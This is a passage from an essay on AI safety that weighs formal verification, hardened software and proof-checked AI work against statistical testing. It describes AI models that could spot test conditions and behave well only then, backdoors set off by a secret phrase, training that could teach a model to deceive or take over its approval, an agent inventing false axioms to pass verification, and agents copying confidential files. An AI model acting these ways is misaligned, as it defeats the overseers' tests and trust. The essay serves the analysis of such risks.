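A user can turn a general question-answering system into an agent by calling it in a loop. This is a strong objection to releasing such a system as if it were only a tool, but it applies much less to narrow programs. A program proved to return delivery routes will return a route each time, however often a loop calls it. However, a general system is useful for the same reason that it is easy to turn into an agent, so people will want general systems too.

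### Hardening the software that AI could attack

The case for verifying ordinary software has become stronger because AI is good at finding faults in it. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann's 2026 letter in SoTA Letters, describes reports that Anthropic's models had found thousands of vulnerabilities. One had been in the Linux kernel since 2003, and another had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful auditing, for 27 years. To find them, a short script asked a model to read each file, look for something an attacker could exploit, and check that the exploit worked.

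Defenders can use the same models to find and fix bugs, but Ammann argues that attackers keep an advantage. A defender has to write the fix, test it and install it on systems that may not be able to stop running. An attacker can also succeed with a single remaining bug. Suppose a program has 1,000 exploitable bugs and its developers fix 99 per cent of them. If an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of finding each of the remaining ten, the chance of finding at least one is

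1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

A proof that a program has no bugs of a certain kind ends this race for that kind. There is some practical evidence that such proofs work against skilled attackers. Between 2012 and 2017, the American defence research agency DARPA ran HACMS, a programme that built partly verified flight software, including software for a helicopter that can carry a crew. Ammann reports that expert attackers could not break the software.

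ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can make this kind of protection practical for widely used software. They cover software ranging from code on millions of Android devices to systems for containing AI agents. The call for proposals set out eight-week stages of work, with independent attackers testing the results of each. Private companies are also entering the field. Clark Barrett, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, has co-founded &Truth to verify software with AI and Lean, according to Cade Metz of The New York Times. Metz adds that designers cannot foresee everything that will happen once people use an application.

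Hardened software would limit both what a misbehaving AI could do and what criminals could do with AI. It helps even if only some organisations adopt it, whereas a gatekeeper plan fails if one developer of dangerous AI ignores it. But it only blocks attacks that exploit software faults, so an AI could still gain access by persuading an employee to reveal a password.

Wrong settings are another way round a proof. In 2026 AI developers disclosed that models had reached real organisations' systems during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. A verified container would not necessarily have prevented this. Suppose engineers prove the following about a container:

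for every program p and address a: if p sends data to a, then a is on the approved list

An engineer then enters a range of addresses meant to cover only practice machines, but it also includes a real company's server. A model that attacks the server has not broken the container, and the theorem is still true.

Formal methods can help with settings too. A solver could check the approved list against a rule that no test may reach the public internet, and reject the mistake before the test starts. But the container's proof doesn't cover writing the rule, running the check after every change, or keeping an accurate record of which machines are real, so somebody must do that work.

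The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, raised the same issue with Dalrymple. He accepted that Amazon could prove that one customer's program cannot escape its container and affect another customer's, but he could not see how such proofs would add up to the protection people want from AI as a whole. Dalrymple replied that cyberattacks are currently the main danger from rogue AI and that, unlike other attacks, they can in principle be fully defended against. If he is right about the danger, hardening is valuable, but it does not address harms in which every program works as intended.

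### When testing is the only evidence

If learned models take over more of what software does, safety will depend more on statistics. Statistical testing can be enough for moderate risks, as it is for drugs. For very rare disasters, the number of tests needed is impractical, as it is for airliners. If customers give a model a billion tasks a year, and society will accept at most a one in ten chance of a catastrophic action in that time, then by the rule of three testers would need about 30 billion trials without a catastrophic action.

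Even experts can overstate what a clean record shows. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a car which drives a million miles without its test driver stepping in probably fails less than once per million miles. Under the rule of three, that record supports only an upper limit of about three failures per million miles, at 95 per cent confidence. They add that the result might no longer hold if other drivers began to behave more aggressively around such cars.

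Test results can also fail to predict how an AI behaves in use, for reasons that do not apply to cars. A model might detect some feature found only in tests and behave well whenever it is present. It would never fail a test, and a million more tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Someone could also train a model to misbehave only when it receives a secret phrase. If the phrase were 20 letters long, there would be about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, and trying a billion a second would take some 630 billion years.

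Evaluators would therefore need evidence that good behaviour in tests carries over to real use. Testers can search for inputs that cause harm, or randomly vary the details of a simulation so that a model cannot rely on any one of them to recognise the simulation. Researchers can also look inside the network for signs that it distinguishes tests from real use. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that such methods could give much stronger bounds than developers have for current models, but they think that every empirical method needs strong assumptions, and that these are least safe for capable systems over long periods.

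Alignment training, or training a model to act as people intend, would have to replace the missing specification. People can judge examples of acting well, as they can with film reviews, even though they cannot write a formula for it. The risk is that the model learns something else that fits the examples. A model trained to win people's approval might learn to be helpful, or it might learn to deceive them or take control of how they give approval. Its scores could look the same in either case until it had a chance to deceive them or take control.

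Dalrymple has become more optimistic about training than he was when he led Safeguarded AI. In the interview he put the chance of catastrophe below 5 per cent, partly because he thinks recent models have begun to show wisdom in conversation. He admits he cannot pass this evidence on to others, so it should not persuade them much. He now expects both trustworthy and rogue AI systems, and hopes the trustworthy ones will cooperate by proving things to each other.

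Like having one model check another, this works only if the members do not share faults. If each of five AI systems acts against its users on one task in 1,000, and three must agree before the group acts, the chance of a harmful majority is about one in 100 million if they fail independently, but could still be one in 1,000 if all five are copies of the same system. The Cognitive Revolution's notes on the interview describe groups made from different models with different instructions, which would reduce this problem, though people would have to measure by how much.

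Proof could also improve training. Dalrymple argued in 2025 that a proof kernel gives feedback that is much harder to cheat than tests. The agent that invented false axioms while verifying Signal's arithmetic library shows that the rest of the set-up must be equally hard to cheat. A model that learns to write honest proofs also may not be honest about matters that nobody can prove.

### Proof as a way to oversee AI work

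When an AI produces more than anyone can read, people may approve work they do not understand. In *Asking the Right Question*, a blog post on a Stanford University site, Brando Miranda (2026) proposes that a person check that a formal statement means what it should, while Lean checks that the proof supports it. His example is Fermat's Last Theorem. Its proof is long and beyond most readers, but the theorem states only that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2.

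This can greatly reduce the reading. In the Signal project, people had to trust only about one line for every 250 lines of proof. But those lines would still take one reader weeks, and a careless reader could approve a statement that omits the main danger. Miranda acknowledges that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof, because it gives people false confidence. Ammann's programme is developing tools that would show reviewers unusual cases and hidden assumptions.

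Miranda thinks the method could eventually cover most of what people care about. He even includes love, arguing that mathematics can express the structure of what people mean by it. He offers this as a provocative opinion and gives no example of how to do it. For now, the method suits mathematics, software and some engineering. A minister who receives a long AI-written report on pension reform can't reduce it to a theorem, although a proof could confirm that its calculations follow from its assumptions.

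The method also checks an agent's work rather than its behavior. An agent might deliver a correct proof and, during the same task, copy confidential files to an outside server. Preventing that requires controls on the agent's actions, and detecting it requires a record of them.

### What would make either trajectory decisive

Proof could settle AI safety only if people could specify the harms that matter most. They can specify memory corruption, overspending and, with more work, breaches of message secrecy. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm and causation, but Dalrymple and colleagues accept that neither is easy to formalise in general. Nobody has a specification that separates manipulation from honest persuasion.

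The world model would also have to be right about everything that affects those harms. This is most plausible for systems that engineers designed, such as a power grid, where they know the parts and can install sensors. It is least plausible for disease, politics and markets, where people respond to what the AI does.

Everyone able to build dangerous AI would then have to use the verifier, because even one developer who didn't could release an unverified system. The leaders of Safeguarded AI changed their plans because they stopped expecting everyone to use it. Dalrymple acknowledges that a serious accident could make universal use more likely, though he thinks that improbable. The methods would also have to be ready before the systems they are meant to control. In late 2026, the most general tools were still at an early stage, while capable agents were already in wide use.

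The spread of learned software would settle the question against safety if it left nowhere to put a check. Karpathy's imagined computers, in which networks do nearly all the computing, come closest. Even there, a payment has to pass through a bank and a motor command through a controller, and people can keep ordinary, verified code at those points. They may choose not to, because a guard costs money and sometimes blocks useful actions. If the harm comes from advice or persuasion, there may be no such point, because the model's words are themselves the action.

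Proof could also become unnecessary if training and evaluation made models dependable enough to run without guards. Developers would need tests that predict how models behave outside the laboratory, including in situations that AI itself has changed. The incidents of 2026 are a reason to doubt that developers have such tests. The incidents are weaker evidence of what the models were trying to do, because a misconfigured test can present a real company's server as a permitted target.
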